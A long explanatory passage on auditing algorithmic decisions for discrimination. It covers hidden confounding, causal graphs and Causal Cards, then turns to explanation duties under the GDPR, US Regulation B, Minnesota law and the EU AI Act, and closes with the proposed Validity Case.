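Unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, changed slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misfit of the model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the last, so the middle of the curve is the most reliable part. A second experiment, on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, gave a similar curve. It used three satisfaction scores whose noise could be correlated. With three variables, the analysis has to search for the worst combination of correlations, because some combinations are impossible. For example, if one variable's noise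 has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise of each of the other two, the noise of those two cannot be uncorrelated.

In both experiments, the fair predictor scored better at every correlation than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. This is weak evidence that the fair predictor remains fairer under hidden confounding, because the scores measure different things. The fair predictor's score is how much a person's prediction changes with race, while an ordinary predictor's score is how much its predictions differ from the fair predictor's. An ordinary predictor could therefore score badly just because it used more information.

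The method also assumes that noise is added to each equation and follows a bell curve. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) drops that assumption and computes bounds for three quantities: the direct effect of group membership on an outcome, the indirect effect through mediators, and the spurious effect, which comes from factors associated with group membership but not caused by it. Its main example is the effect of race on prison sentences.

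The auditor chooses a number Γ, which limits how much a hidden factor's frequency in one group can differ from its frequency among comparable defendants overall. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. If the two groups are equally large and Γ = 2, the factor's frequency in a group can be from two thirds to four thirds of its overall frequency. Suppose 30% of defendants have unstable housing, and this adds 12 months to a sentence. The groups could then have rates of 40% and 20%, so housing could explain up to 2.4 months of the difference in their average sentences, enough to account for a 2-month gap but not a 4-month one. Schröder and colleagues' bounds cover every hidden factor within the chosen limit, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which one matters.

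Housing is listed among the hidden confounders, which is itself a claim about the causal graph. If landlords discriminate, race affects housing, and any longer sentences that result are part of race's indirect effect. An auditor who corrects for housing as a confounder would then remove part of the effect they set out to measure.

### When the outcome itself is unreliable

Faulty or missing outcomes can undermine even a fairness test that makes no causal claim. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) studies three such problems, none of which is hidden confounding in the usual sense.

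- Proxy labels: an employer wants to predict how good an employee somebody will be, but trains the model on performance reviews, which may be biased.
- Selection: a bank knows who repaid only among the people to whom it lent.
- Other policies of the same firm: a bank that charges one group higher interest makes repayment harder for that group, then treats the defaults as evidence of risk.

Suppose a new lending model approves 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups. The bank's old procedure had lent to 30 of those 50 in each group, and 27 of the 30 repaid. The model looks 90% accurate for both groups, but nobody knows whether the other 20 in each group would have repaid. If none of them would, the repayment rate among the 50 is 54%, and if all of them would, it is 94%. The two groups' repayment rates could therefore differ by up to 40 percentage points in either direction. If the bank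 can justify assuming that at least 12 of the 20 in each group would repay, the largest possible gap falls to 16 points.

The approval rates in this example are certain, since they don't depend on repayment. Fawkes and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed such ranges for real benchmark datasets and several kinds of classifier. Demographic parity, which compares approval rates, was the most robust measure, and predictive parity, which compares how often approvals turn out well, was the most fragile. Realistic faults in the data could make the range too wide for the measure to be useful. Fawkes and colleagues identified at least one of the three problems in every dataset they reviewed, and all three in about 60%.

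A robust measure may still be the wrong one. We can't learn from equal approval rates who would have repaid, and the rates depend on who applies. If women have learned not to apply to a certain firm, its treatment of those who do apply can look fair.

### Three graphs from one dataset

All of these analyses start from a causal graph that somebody has drawn. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from data instead. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three of these algorithms on UCI Adult, a standard dataset of census records. They looked for directed paths from race, sex, age and marital status to salary, which the dataset records only as above or below $50,000.

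| Algorithm | How it works | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Removes links between variables that are independent given others, then directs the remaining arrows where it can | An arrow from sex to salary, and several longer paths through variables such as marital status and working hours |
| GES | Adds and removes arrows to improve a score for fit and simplicity | An arrow from sex to salary, but no path from race |
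| FCI | Works like PC, but allows for hidden common causes | Only marital status had a fully directed path to salary |

An employer who used only GES could conclude that race has no effect on pay. An auditor who used only PC could decide to investigate working hours, and one who used only FCI would have little evidence to guide an investigation. No path from any of the four attributes was fully directed in all three graphs.

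The three algorithms' results are not equally credible here, and Zanna and colleagues do not claim that they are. PC and GES assume that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. That assumption is almost certainly false, because the dataset has no information on inherited wealth, discrimination or access to good schools. FCI's result, which is less definite about the direction of the arrows, is therefore the most believable of the three. An auditor could improve all three results by ruling out absurd arrows, such as one from salary to age, but Zanna and colleagues' documentation of the example lists no such restriction.

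The example concerns the causes of people's pay, not a lender's or employer's decisions. An auditor who can query a deployed model can establish some of the arrows by experiment, including any from a gender field to the decision. Discovery algorithms would be more useful for arrows further back in the graph, but their assumptions are hardest to defend there.

### Causal Cards

Zanna and colleagues propose a document called a Causal Card to keep such disagreements from being left out of the final report. The card records the claim and the decision it concerns, the graphs considered, the important assumptions and omissions, how the finding changes under alternatives, its status, and what the institution did as a result.

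A claim's status is stable if the claim holds under every plausible alternative considered, assumption-sensitive if it changes when a particular assumption changes, and unresolved if the evidence is insufficient to decide it. The status applies to a claim rather than a whole graph, so one graph can support claims of different status. The labels might apply as follows to the applicant who was refused with an income of 30 and debts of 14.

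| Claim | Low-pay model | Unstable-work model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| With debts of 10 on the form, the score would have been 60 | True | True | Stable |
| If the applicant had really earned 34, the score would have been 60 | True | False: 56 | Assumption-sensitive |
| Discrimination by employers lowered the applicant's income | Not in the model | Not in the model | Unresolved |

The card also affects how an auditor words a negative result. The auditor can accurately write "GES found no path from race to salary in these data", but the analysis cannot support the stronger claim that race does not affect salary.

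In their own card for the Adult data, Zanna and colleagues give the status as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved", which combines two cases that are useful to separate. An auditor can name the assumption behind an assumption-sensitive claim and look for evidence about it, but may not know where to start with an unresolved one.

A bigger weakness is that the label depends on which alternative graphs the analyst tries. A lender could compare three nearly identical graphs and report a stable finding. Zanna and colleagues accept that they have no general rule for choosing the alternatives, and they have not tested whether auditors or managers would use the cards well. Requiring the card to list every graph considered, with reasons for excluding others, at least lets critics challenge the selection. They add that an unresolved finding does not justify doing nothing, because the possible harm may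 be serious enough to warrant precautions.

### Committing to a graph in advance

A lender that chooses its causal graph after a complaint can pick one that makes a gender disparity look harmless. To prevent this, *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that the lender publish its graph before deployment and mark each path from gender to the decision as acceptable or unacceptable. Every decision record includes a digital fingerprint of the graph, so that later changes to it can be detected. The scheme assumes that the lender creates the records honestly.

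The Causal Harm Rate measures discrimination as the share of applicants whose decision would change if their gender changed along the unacceptable paths only. Acceptable mediators, such as debt relative to income, keep their recorded values. A rate above 0.05 counts as a failure.

Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the measure on 10,000 invented applicants, whose characteristics match published totals from the Palestine Monetary Authority. They created four versions of the data and trained a model on each.

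| How gender affects the outcome | Harm rate | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described as no effect | 0.012 | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| Only through acceptable mediators | 0.000 | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| Direct discrimination | 0.430 | 45.0% | 16.3% |
| Through age, with a penalty above 55 | 0.386 | 30.6% | 20.9% |

They then re-audited the model with direct discrimination, using a graph that left out the arrow from gender to the decision. The harm rate fell from 0.430 to 0.012, well under the limit, although the model still approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women. When they instead added an arrow that did not belong in the graph, the rate was 0.445, close to the original 0.430.

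Wrongly including an arrow and wrongly omitting one have different consequences because an arrow only allows for an effect, and the data then determine its size, which may be zero. Omitting the arrow fixes the effect at zero before anyone looks at the data. An auditor who is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the graph should therefore usually ask the lender to include it.

An analysis of hidden confounding can miss this mistake too. Kareem and Çeliktaş added a hidden confounder of increasing strength and concluded that the finding of discrimination is robust, because the lower end of the confidence interval never fell below about 0.21. But they ran this check with the correct graph, and leaving out one arrow changed the result far more than the strongest confounder they tried.

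### How an auditor could catch the missing arrow

If the lender commits to a graph in advance, the omission becomes permanent and public, but auditors can also test the graph. If gender affects the decision only through the declared mediators, the decision should not depend on gender once those mediators are held fixed. An auditor can check this without knowing the right graph.

With query access, the auditor changes only the gender field and checks whether any decision changes. With records only, the auditor compares men and women who have the same values for every declared input. In the equations for direct discrimination, the penalty for women is 0.6 on the log-odds scale, which reduces an even chance of a favourable outcome to about 35%. At those odds, a lender would approve about 100 of 200 men and 71 of 200 women with the same records. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in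 fewer than one in a hundred samples, so the auditor could reject the lender's graph.

A failed test shows that the graph is wrong, but not necessarily that the lender penalises women. Suppose applicants get a high credit score if they are men or have a steady job, and loan officers approve those with a steady job. Among applicants with high scores, every woman has a steady job but some men do not, so women are approved more often. This difference appears even though gender has no direct effect on the decision, because having a steady job, which the lender's graph omits, affects both the score and the decision. To find out whether gender has a direct effect, the auditor needs data on applicants' jobs, or an experiment that changes only the gender on the form.

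If the sample is large enough, passing the test is some evidence against direct discrimination, but it doesn't show that the declared mediators are free of discrimination.

### Checking the paper against its own equations

Deriving a consequence and checking it also reveals problems in Kareem and Çeliktaş's results. Their printed equations draw age from the same distribution for men and women. Changing an applicant's gender therefore does not change their age, and a penalty for applicants over 55 affects men and women equally. The harm rate through age should be zero, but the paper reports 0.386. Women's lower approval rate in that version could come entirely from the equation for credit scores, which subtracts 50 points for one gender in all four versions.

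The first two rows of the results don't fit the equations either. The version described as having no gender effect uses the same printed equations as the version with acceptable mediators. Their approval rates are identical, as they should be, but their harm rates are 0.012 and 0.000. With the direct arrow left out, the graph contains no unacceptable path, so the 0.012 should be exactly zero by definition.

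The researchers' code may differ from their printed equations. Until somebody reconciles the two, the figures of 0.430 and 0.012 are best treated as an illustration. The argument about the missing arrow still holds, because it follows from the definition of the harm rate, not from the simulation.

Kareem and Çeliktaş also argue that ordinary fairness measures understate discrimination. On real German credit data, they report a harm rate of 0.204, while the gap in approval rates between men and women was 0.087. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because changes in opposite directions both count towards the harm rate but cancel out in an average, as with the form field that helped half the applicants and harmed the other half. The result also depends on assuming a direct arrow from sex to the decision, and nobody knows the true graph for these data.

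### Facts about paths, and judgements about them

Two auditors can agree on every arrow in a graph and still disagree about whether a lender discriminates. In the version of the synthetic data with acceptable mediators, the harm rate was 0.000, so the lender passes. Kareem and Çeliktaş also applied a stricter measure, which counts every path from gender to the decision as unacceptable, to the same model. It gave 0.06, above the limit of 0.05, so the lender fails. They call this a false positive because the institution had declared the mediators acceptable, but a critic would dispute whether the institution should have the power to decide that.

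Popoola and Sheppard describe two ways for a fairness test to specify how a protected attribute may influence a decision. Path-specific counterfactual fairness permits influence along approved paths, while "no unresolved discrimination" permits it only through approved variables. In both cases, someone must choose the approved paths or variables before the analysis starts.

It helps to sort disputes by what could settle them.

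| Dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the model use gender when the other fields stay the same? | Queries to the model |
| Do career breaks lower women's credit scores? | Credit and employment histories, with assumptions about hidden causes |
| May a lender refuse somebody because of a career break? | Law, policy and moral argument |

Evidence can inform the last kind of dispute without settling it. If career breaks did not predict missed payments, few people would defend using them. If they did, some would accept the practice as sound lending and others would object that it penalises women for doing more of the childcare, and more data would not change either position.

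Kareem and Çeliktaş asked two experts to draw the graph and label its arrows independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts reached 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are acceptable. The researchers resolved disagreements by consulting supervisory guidance and earlier work on causal fairness. That is reasonable, but an audit should report each resolution as a decision and include the result under the other labelling.

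The choice of which paths to forbid can also determine whether the audit is possible. Avin and colleagues prove that every path-specific effect that experiments can identify is equivalent to one that switches off only arrows leaving the cause. A regulator who accepts the effect of gender on income but forbids a direct effect on the score is therefore forbidding something the audit can measure, at least when there are no hidden common causes. A regulator who accepts the influence of income on the score but forbids its influence through debt makes income a recanting witness. The lender could then report only a range, or a single number that depends on a further assumption, such as that the equations are linear.

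## What transparency law asks for, and what an explanation can supply

A law that entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision may entitle them to any of four claims. For the applicant whom the bank refused with an income of 30 and debts of 14, they would be:

- a description of the procedure: a network scores each application, and the bank refuses those that score below 60;
- the inputs that mattered: chiefly the debts;
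- a counterfactual: with debts of 10 on the form, the score would have been 60;
- a justification of the inference: people with forms like this one are unlikely to repay.

The bank can support the first three by running its own network. For the fourth it needs evidence about borrowers.

### The procedure actually applied

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the company must still let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

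People need information about a decision to contest it, so Articles 13 to 15 entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time a company obtains the data, usually before it has made a decision, so the company can only describe the procedure in general terms. Article 15 applies when somebody asks for the information, and can cover a decision the company has already made.

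One company often calculates a score and another acts on it. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Whether a lender does so is a causal question, but the evidence in the case was an association. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. A bank that could also see applicants' missed payments might have refused many of the same people without the score.

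*How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, points out that the SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much the agency has to reveal. The CJEU addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her a score that implied very good credit, and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing her right to an explanation decided that this was enough.

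The CJEU ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it described to CK, it has to explain how it reached the real one. Describing a different procedure would not comply, even if that procedure could have led to the refusal.

The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A short account of a scorecard that adds up a few points can be exact, but any summary of a neural network short enough to satisfy the Court leaves something out. Different summaries can also fit the same scores, as they did for the bank's network. The ruling does not require a company to say what it assumed in choosing one summary over another.

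For profiling like CK's, the CJEU suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. Such a claim is identifiable because the company can rerun its model with the altered data. But a true counterfactual can leave out the cause the applicant would most want to contest. Suppose another bank computes its score as 60 plus income minus twice the debt, then subtracts 8 points for certain postcodes. An applicant from one of those postcodes, with an income of 30 and debts of 14, scores 54. The bank can truthfully reply that debts of 11 would have raised the score to 60, enough for approval, without mentioning that the same applicant would have scored 62 in a postcode with no deduction.

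The ruling partly guards against this by also requiring that the explanation let people understand which of their data the company used. The applicant would learn that the bank considered the postcode, but not that it changed the outcome.

### Who gets to check the company's account

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving CK much more: her data, the formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. Anyone recalculating a score needs the intervals to know, for example, whether everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same points. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list other scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company's account was accurate.

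The CJEU did not make this list a general requirement. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

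So the person receives a summary, and an authority or a court can obtain the evidence behind it. Under the GDPR, supervisory authorities may demand all the information they need for their work. With the model and CK's records, an authority could rerun her case and establish which inputs changed her score. It would have to switch parts of a network on and off, as with neurons A and B, to choose between rival accounts of the network's internal computation. A judge cannot do that by reading the file, so the right to see the evidence is of limited use without an expert to run the tests.

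These rules may change. The European Commission's proposed GDPR reform included a new version of Article 22, but an early Council draft appeared to drop it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. National governments agreed their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of that position, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), mentions lighter information duties in low-risk situations but no change to Article 22. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position when The Paypers reported on the Council vote in *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The existing Articles 13 to 15 and 22 therefore still apply in December 2026.

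### Reasons for a refusal, and advice for next time

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the main reasons and cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

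This is a duty to name the inputs that mattered, not to give a counterfactual or justify the inference. Which inputs mattered most depends on the comparison the lender chooses. Among other methods, the commentary allows the lender to look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average applicant. In this invented scorecard, the pass mark is 40.

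| | Income | Debts | Time at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 10 | 12 | 5 | 27 |
| Average for those who just passed | 14 | 20 | 6 | 40 |
| Average for all applicants | 22 | 15 | 6 | 43 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is 8 points on debts when compared with applicants who barely passed, but 12 points on income when compared with all applicants. A lender that gives one main reason could name either. Each answer is identifiable once we know the comparison, but the lender doesn't have to tell the applicant which comparison it used.

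A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, often with Shapley values. This requires the lender to choose a baseline and a way to treat correlated inputs, and the applicant sees neither choice.

Some newer state laws go further. Since July 2025, the Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act has given people the right to learn why profiling led to a significant decision about them. If feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision, and what they could do to get one in future. Querying the model may not be enough to identify this advice. A company could say "earn 4,000 more" by assuming the low-pay model, and the law does not require it to disclose that assumption.

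The Minnesota law exempts banks and data about job applicants, so it would not cover the loan or the hiring example. It could apply to a large landlord that scores prospective tenants itself. Illinois law has covered hiring since January 2026, but it only requires employers to give notice that they use AI in hiring decisions.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit assessment. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. (The definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act.)

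Article 10(2)(d) comes closest to requiring an identification assumption, because it makes providers formulate their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent. For the employer's system that predicts who will stay for two years, a provider might write "length of service shows whether someone stayed". It might also write "length of service shows diligence", which an auditor could test with exit interviews. If 25 of the 40 people who left had moved to better-paid jobs, the assumption would look weak.

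The article does not give applicants a right to see the assumption or specify how to test it. It concerns data, so it does not cover claims about the inside of a network. It also binds the provider, but the idea that a low score means laziness may come from a manager at the company that bought the system.

As Mukundan and colleagues note, the Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. One of its recitals cites the scientific limitations of such systems.

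Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, including the system's general logic and the assumptions behind its main design choices. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that help them interpret the output. In these instructions, the provider could warn an employer that a low score predicts a short stay in the job and does not measure character.

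Article 86 is the only one of these provisions addressed to the person affected. A person harmed by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The provider's role is to supply the information from which the deployer constructs the explanation, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers from agentliability-eu.pages.dev. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply when a loan officer reads a system's score and then decides.

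The system's role in such a decision is hard to establish. Suppose a bank hides the score from its officers in a random half of cases. The officers refuse 40% of applicants when they cannot see the score and 50% when they can. By the Tian-Pearl bounds, showing the score would turn an approval into a refusal for between 10% and 50% of applicants. For a refused applicant whose score the officer saw, the probability that the score made the difference is between 20% and 100%.

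The bank could get a much better answer by asking officers to record a provisional decision before they see the score. If an officer first writes "approve" and then refuses, the score probably changed the decision. This assumes that writing down a first view does not affect the final decision. The bank could test that assumption by having only half its officers record one. Article 86 does not require this record.

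### Which duties apply in December 2026

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. For systems used in fields such as credit and employment, Articles 10, 11 and 13 now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is not in the postponed sections, and the Omnibus does not amend it, so read literally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. The amended Article 111 also applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the high-risk rules take effect only if their design changes significantly from then on. If that limit covers Article 86, a bank with an existing system owes nobody an explanation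 under it yet, and may never owe one if it does not significantly change the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Until a court settles the point, an applicant would do better to rely on Article 15 of the GDPR where the decision was solely automated.

Regulators will get far more information than applicants do. The European Parliament and Council of the EU allowed the Commission's AI Office to order access to the systems it supervises directly, question staff about them and appoint outside experts. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through the national authority that supervises the system. An equality body could therefore read the assumptions about length of service and diligence, which a rejected applicant could not.

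The table compares the duties. "Identifiable" here means that the access the law gives would be enough to settle the claim.

| Duty | Claim it calls for | Identifiable? | Must anyone disclose assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | General procedure | Not by the person, who has only the company's description | No |
| GDPR Article 15 | Procedure actually applied; a counterfactual may be enough | By an authority or court that can test the model, though rival summaries may remain | No |
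| GDPR Article 22 | None, but a right to contest | Does not arise | No |
| US Regulation B | Inputs that mattered most | Only once the comparison is known | No |
| Minnesota law | Reason for the decision, and advice | Not by the person; advice also needs a causal model of their life | No |
| AI Act Article 10(2)(d) | What the data measure, which is part of a justification | Not from the data alone | The provider must formulate them |
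| AI Act Article 11 | Procedure and design choices | Largely, by authorities | Yes, to authorities |
| AI Act Article 13 | How to interpret the output | Not from the instructions alone | Only as far as deployers need them |
| AI Act Article 86 | Role of the system, and main elements of the decision | Often only as a range when a human decides | No |

None of these duties requires a company to justify its inferences about a person to that person. An employer could disclose its procedure, its data and a correct counterfactual, and still have no evidence that the people it rejects lack diligence.

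### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case to fill this gap. In it, an institution sets out the evidence for each claim on which it bases a consequential decision. The claim can be implicit, such as the one made when a message on a manager's screen labels low scorers "unreliable".

The case answers seven questions. The right-hand column shows what the answers would mean for the employer that rejects applicants with a low predicted chance of staying.

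| Question | What the employer would have to address |
|---|---|
| What claim supports the decision? | Whether it is relying on a forecast of length of service or on a judgement of diligence |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | Whether "left" includes people it dismissed, made redundant or moved to another branch |
| What could undermine the inference? | Whether low pay or a bad manager explains the departures |
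| Why does the evidence apply here? | Why records of people it hired tell it about everyone who applies |
| What reliance is justified? | Whether automatic rejection works better than the alternatives, such as a test of relevant skills |
| Who must answer a challenge? | Which named person can examine the evidence, disregard the score and reverse the rejection |
| When must reliance change? | Whether a new pay scale or a new version of the model calls for fresh evidence |

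To answer the question about what could undermine the inference, the institution has to state its identification assumptions, which are the assumptions that rule out competing explanations. It must also report any ambiguity it cannot resolve.

The burden of proof falls on the institution. The provider supplies evidence of what its system can do and where it fails, and the deployer justifies using it on these applicants for this decision. A designated assessor then judges whether the evidence supports the use. Rejected applicants do not have to prove they are diligent, which would be hard when the employer has never measured diligence.

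Mukundan and colleagues derive this burden from *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. An interference with privacy must be proportionate to its purpose. They argue that if a benefit depends on an inference about people, the institution can count that benefit only to the extent that it has substantiated the inference. They also point out that a right to correct one's data does not help someone whose employer reads an accurate employment history as a sign of poor integrity. Their argument extends the judgment considerably, and courts may not accept it. Wachter and Mittelstadt reached a similar position from data protection law in 2019, when they proposed a "right to reasonable inferences".

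### What happens when the support fails

The assessor can reach four findings, each with its own consequence.

1. The claim has no defensible meaning or way of measuring it. The institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
2. The meaning is clear but the evidence is insufficient. The institution must find better evidence, narrow the use or hold off.
3. The evidence supports a limited use. The institution may use the system for that purpose only, with monitoring.
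4. The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails. The institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

In Mukundan and colleagues' worked example, the employer makes three claims: that an applicant is unlikely to stay, that this shows poor diligence, and that rejecting such applicants improves recruitment. They think the employer should withdraw the second claim, including from its recorded reasons and its guidance to managers. The staff records cannot support that claim because they are consistent with any relationship between diligence and length of service.

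The first claim may hold for people like those the employer has already hired, but the new system would also score people like the applicants the employer turned down, for whom it has no outcomes. The third claim needs evidence about the policy of rejecting everyone with a low score, because an accurate forecast doesn't show whether that policy would improve the workforce. The employer would need evidence on both claims before rejecting applicants automatically.

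To get that evidence, the employer could hire some low-scoring applicants and see how long they stay. If the model predicts that 15 of 50 will stay for two years and 35 do, the forecast is wrong for the wider group of applicants. The employer should then stop using the model for that group and reconsider the people it has already rejected.

Even without any of this, the employer might be justified in a narrower use, which is to estimate next year's vacancies from the forecasts for existing staff. That use would be equally justified whether or not the people who leave are diligent.

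The setting matters as well as the claim. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Language models did well on the scenarios alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources. Similarly, testing the hiring model alone would not show how managers interpret its scores.

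### Objections

An institution that writes its own Validity Case can choose convenient assumptions, just as a lender can with a Causal Card or a graph it commits to in advance. Mukundan and colleagues therefore ask for evidence standards to be set before testing where feasible, and for independent assessment when the consequences are severe or the assumptions are disputed. The assessor's independence would depend on who appoints and pays them, and the paper leaves the duties and enforcement powers to whichever law adopts the scheme. Even so, a written assumption is easier to challenge than an unwritten one, since an applicant's lawyer who reads "short service indicates poor diligence" knows what evidence to ask for.

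Few people may ever read the document. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation satisfied the enforcing authority in Vienna, even though the court that referred the case said there were clear signs that it contradicted the facts. Longer paperwork would not have helped if nobody had compared it with the real assessment. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a completed template gives no assurance. They want the software and staff procedures to include limits on use, and they want someone to have the power to suspend the system. For example, if the assessor allows the hiring score only for planning, the employer should remove it from the screen where managers review applications.

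Cost is a more serious problem for small employers, who cannot run a two-year hiring trial. Shared evidence from the provider would reduce duplication, and the depth of the review would depend on how severe the consequences are and how difficult the evidence is, but employers would still need evidence about their own applicants. The cheapest option is usually to claim less for the score, since an employer that uses it only to plan for vacancies needs much less evidence than one that uses it to reject people automatically. If that makes automatic rejection uneconomic for small firms, people will disagree about whether this is a defect of the scheme or its purpose.

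An employer might also drop the system and go back to interviews, which could be worse. Mukundan and colleagues say human procedures need equivalent scrutiny. That position is consistent, but it adds to the burden on employers, who have long used interviews without producing anything like a Validity Case.

Secrecy is the weakest of the objections. Disclosing the assumption that length of service reflects diligence would reveal nothing about a model's weights and would help a competitor little. If the evidence includes trade secrets, an authority or court could examine it and decide what the applicant may have, following the procedure from the Dun & Bradstreet case.

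### Has any regulator adopted it?

No regulator is known to have adopted the Validity Case. In a paper dated October 2026, Mukundan and colleagues describe it as a proposal that still needs testing. They want to know whether different assessors reach consistent conclusions, whether people who complain get a remedy, and whether decisions improve.

Similar requirements already exist in part. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary Playbook for managing AI risks discusses proxies for qualities such as honesty and hireability, and recommends documenting assumptions. Article 10(2)(d) of the AI Act will be binding, but it covers only assumptions about data.

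An older precedent is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines called for evidence that a hiring test was valid when it disproportionately excluded one group. An employer could meet them by showing that test scores correlated with important parts of job performance. It did not have to show why they correlated, unless it claimed that the test measured an underlying trait.
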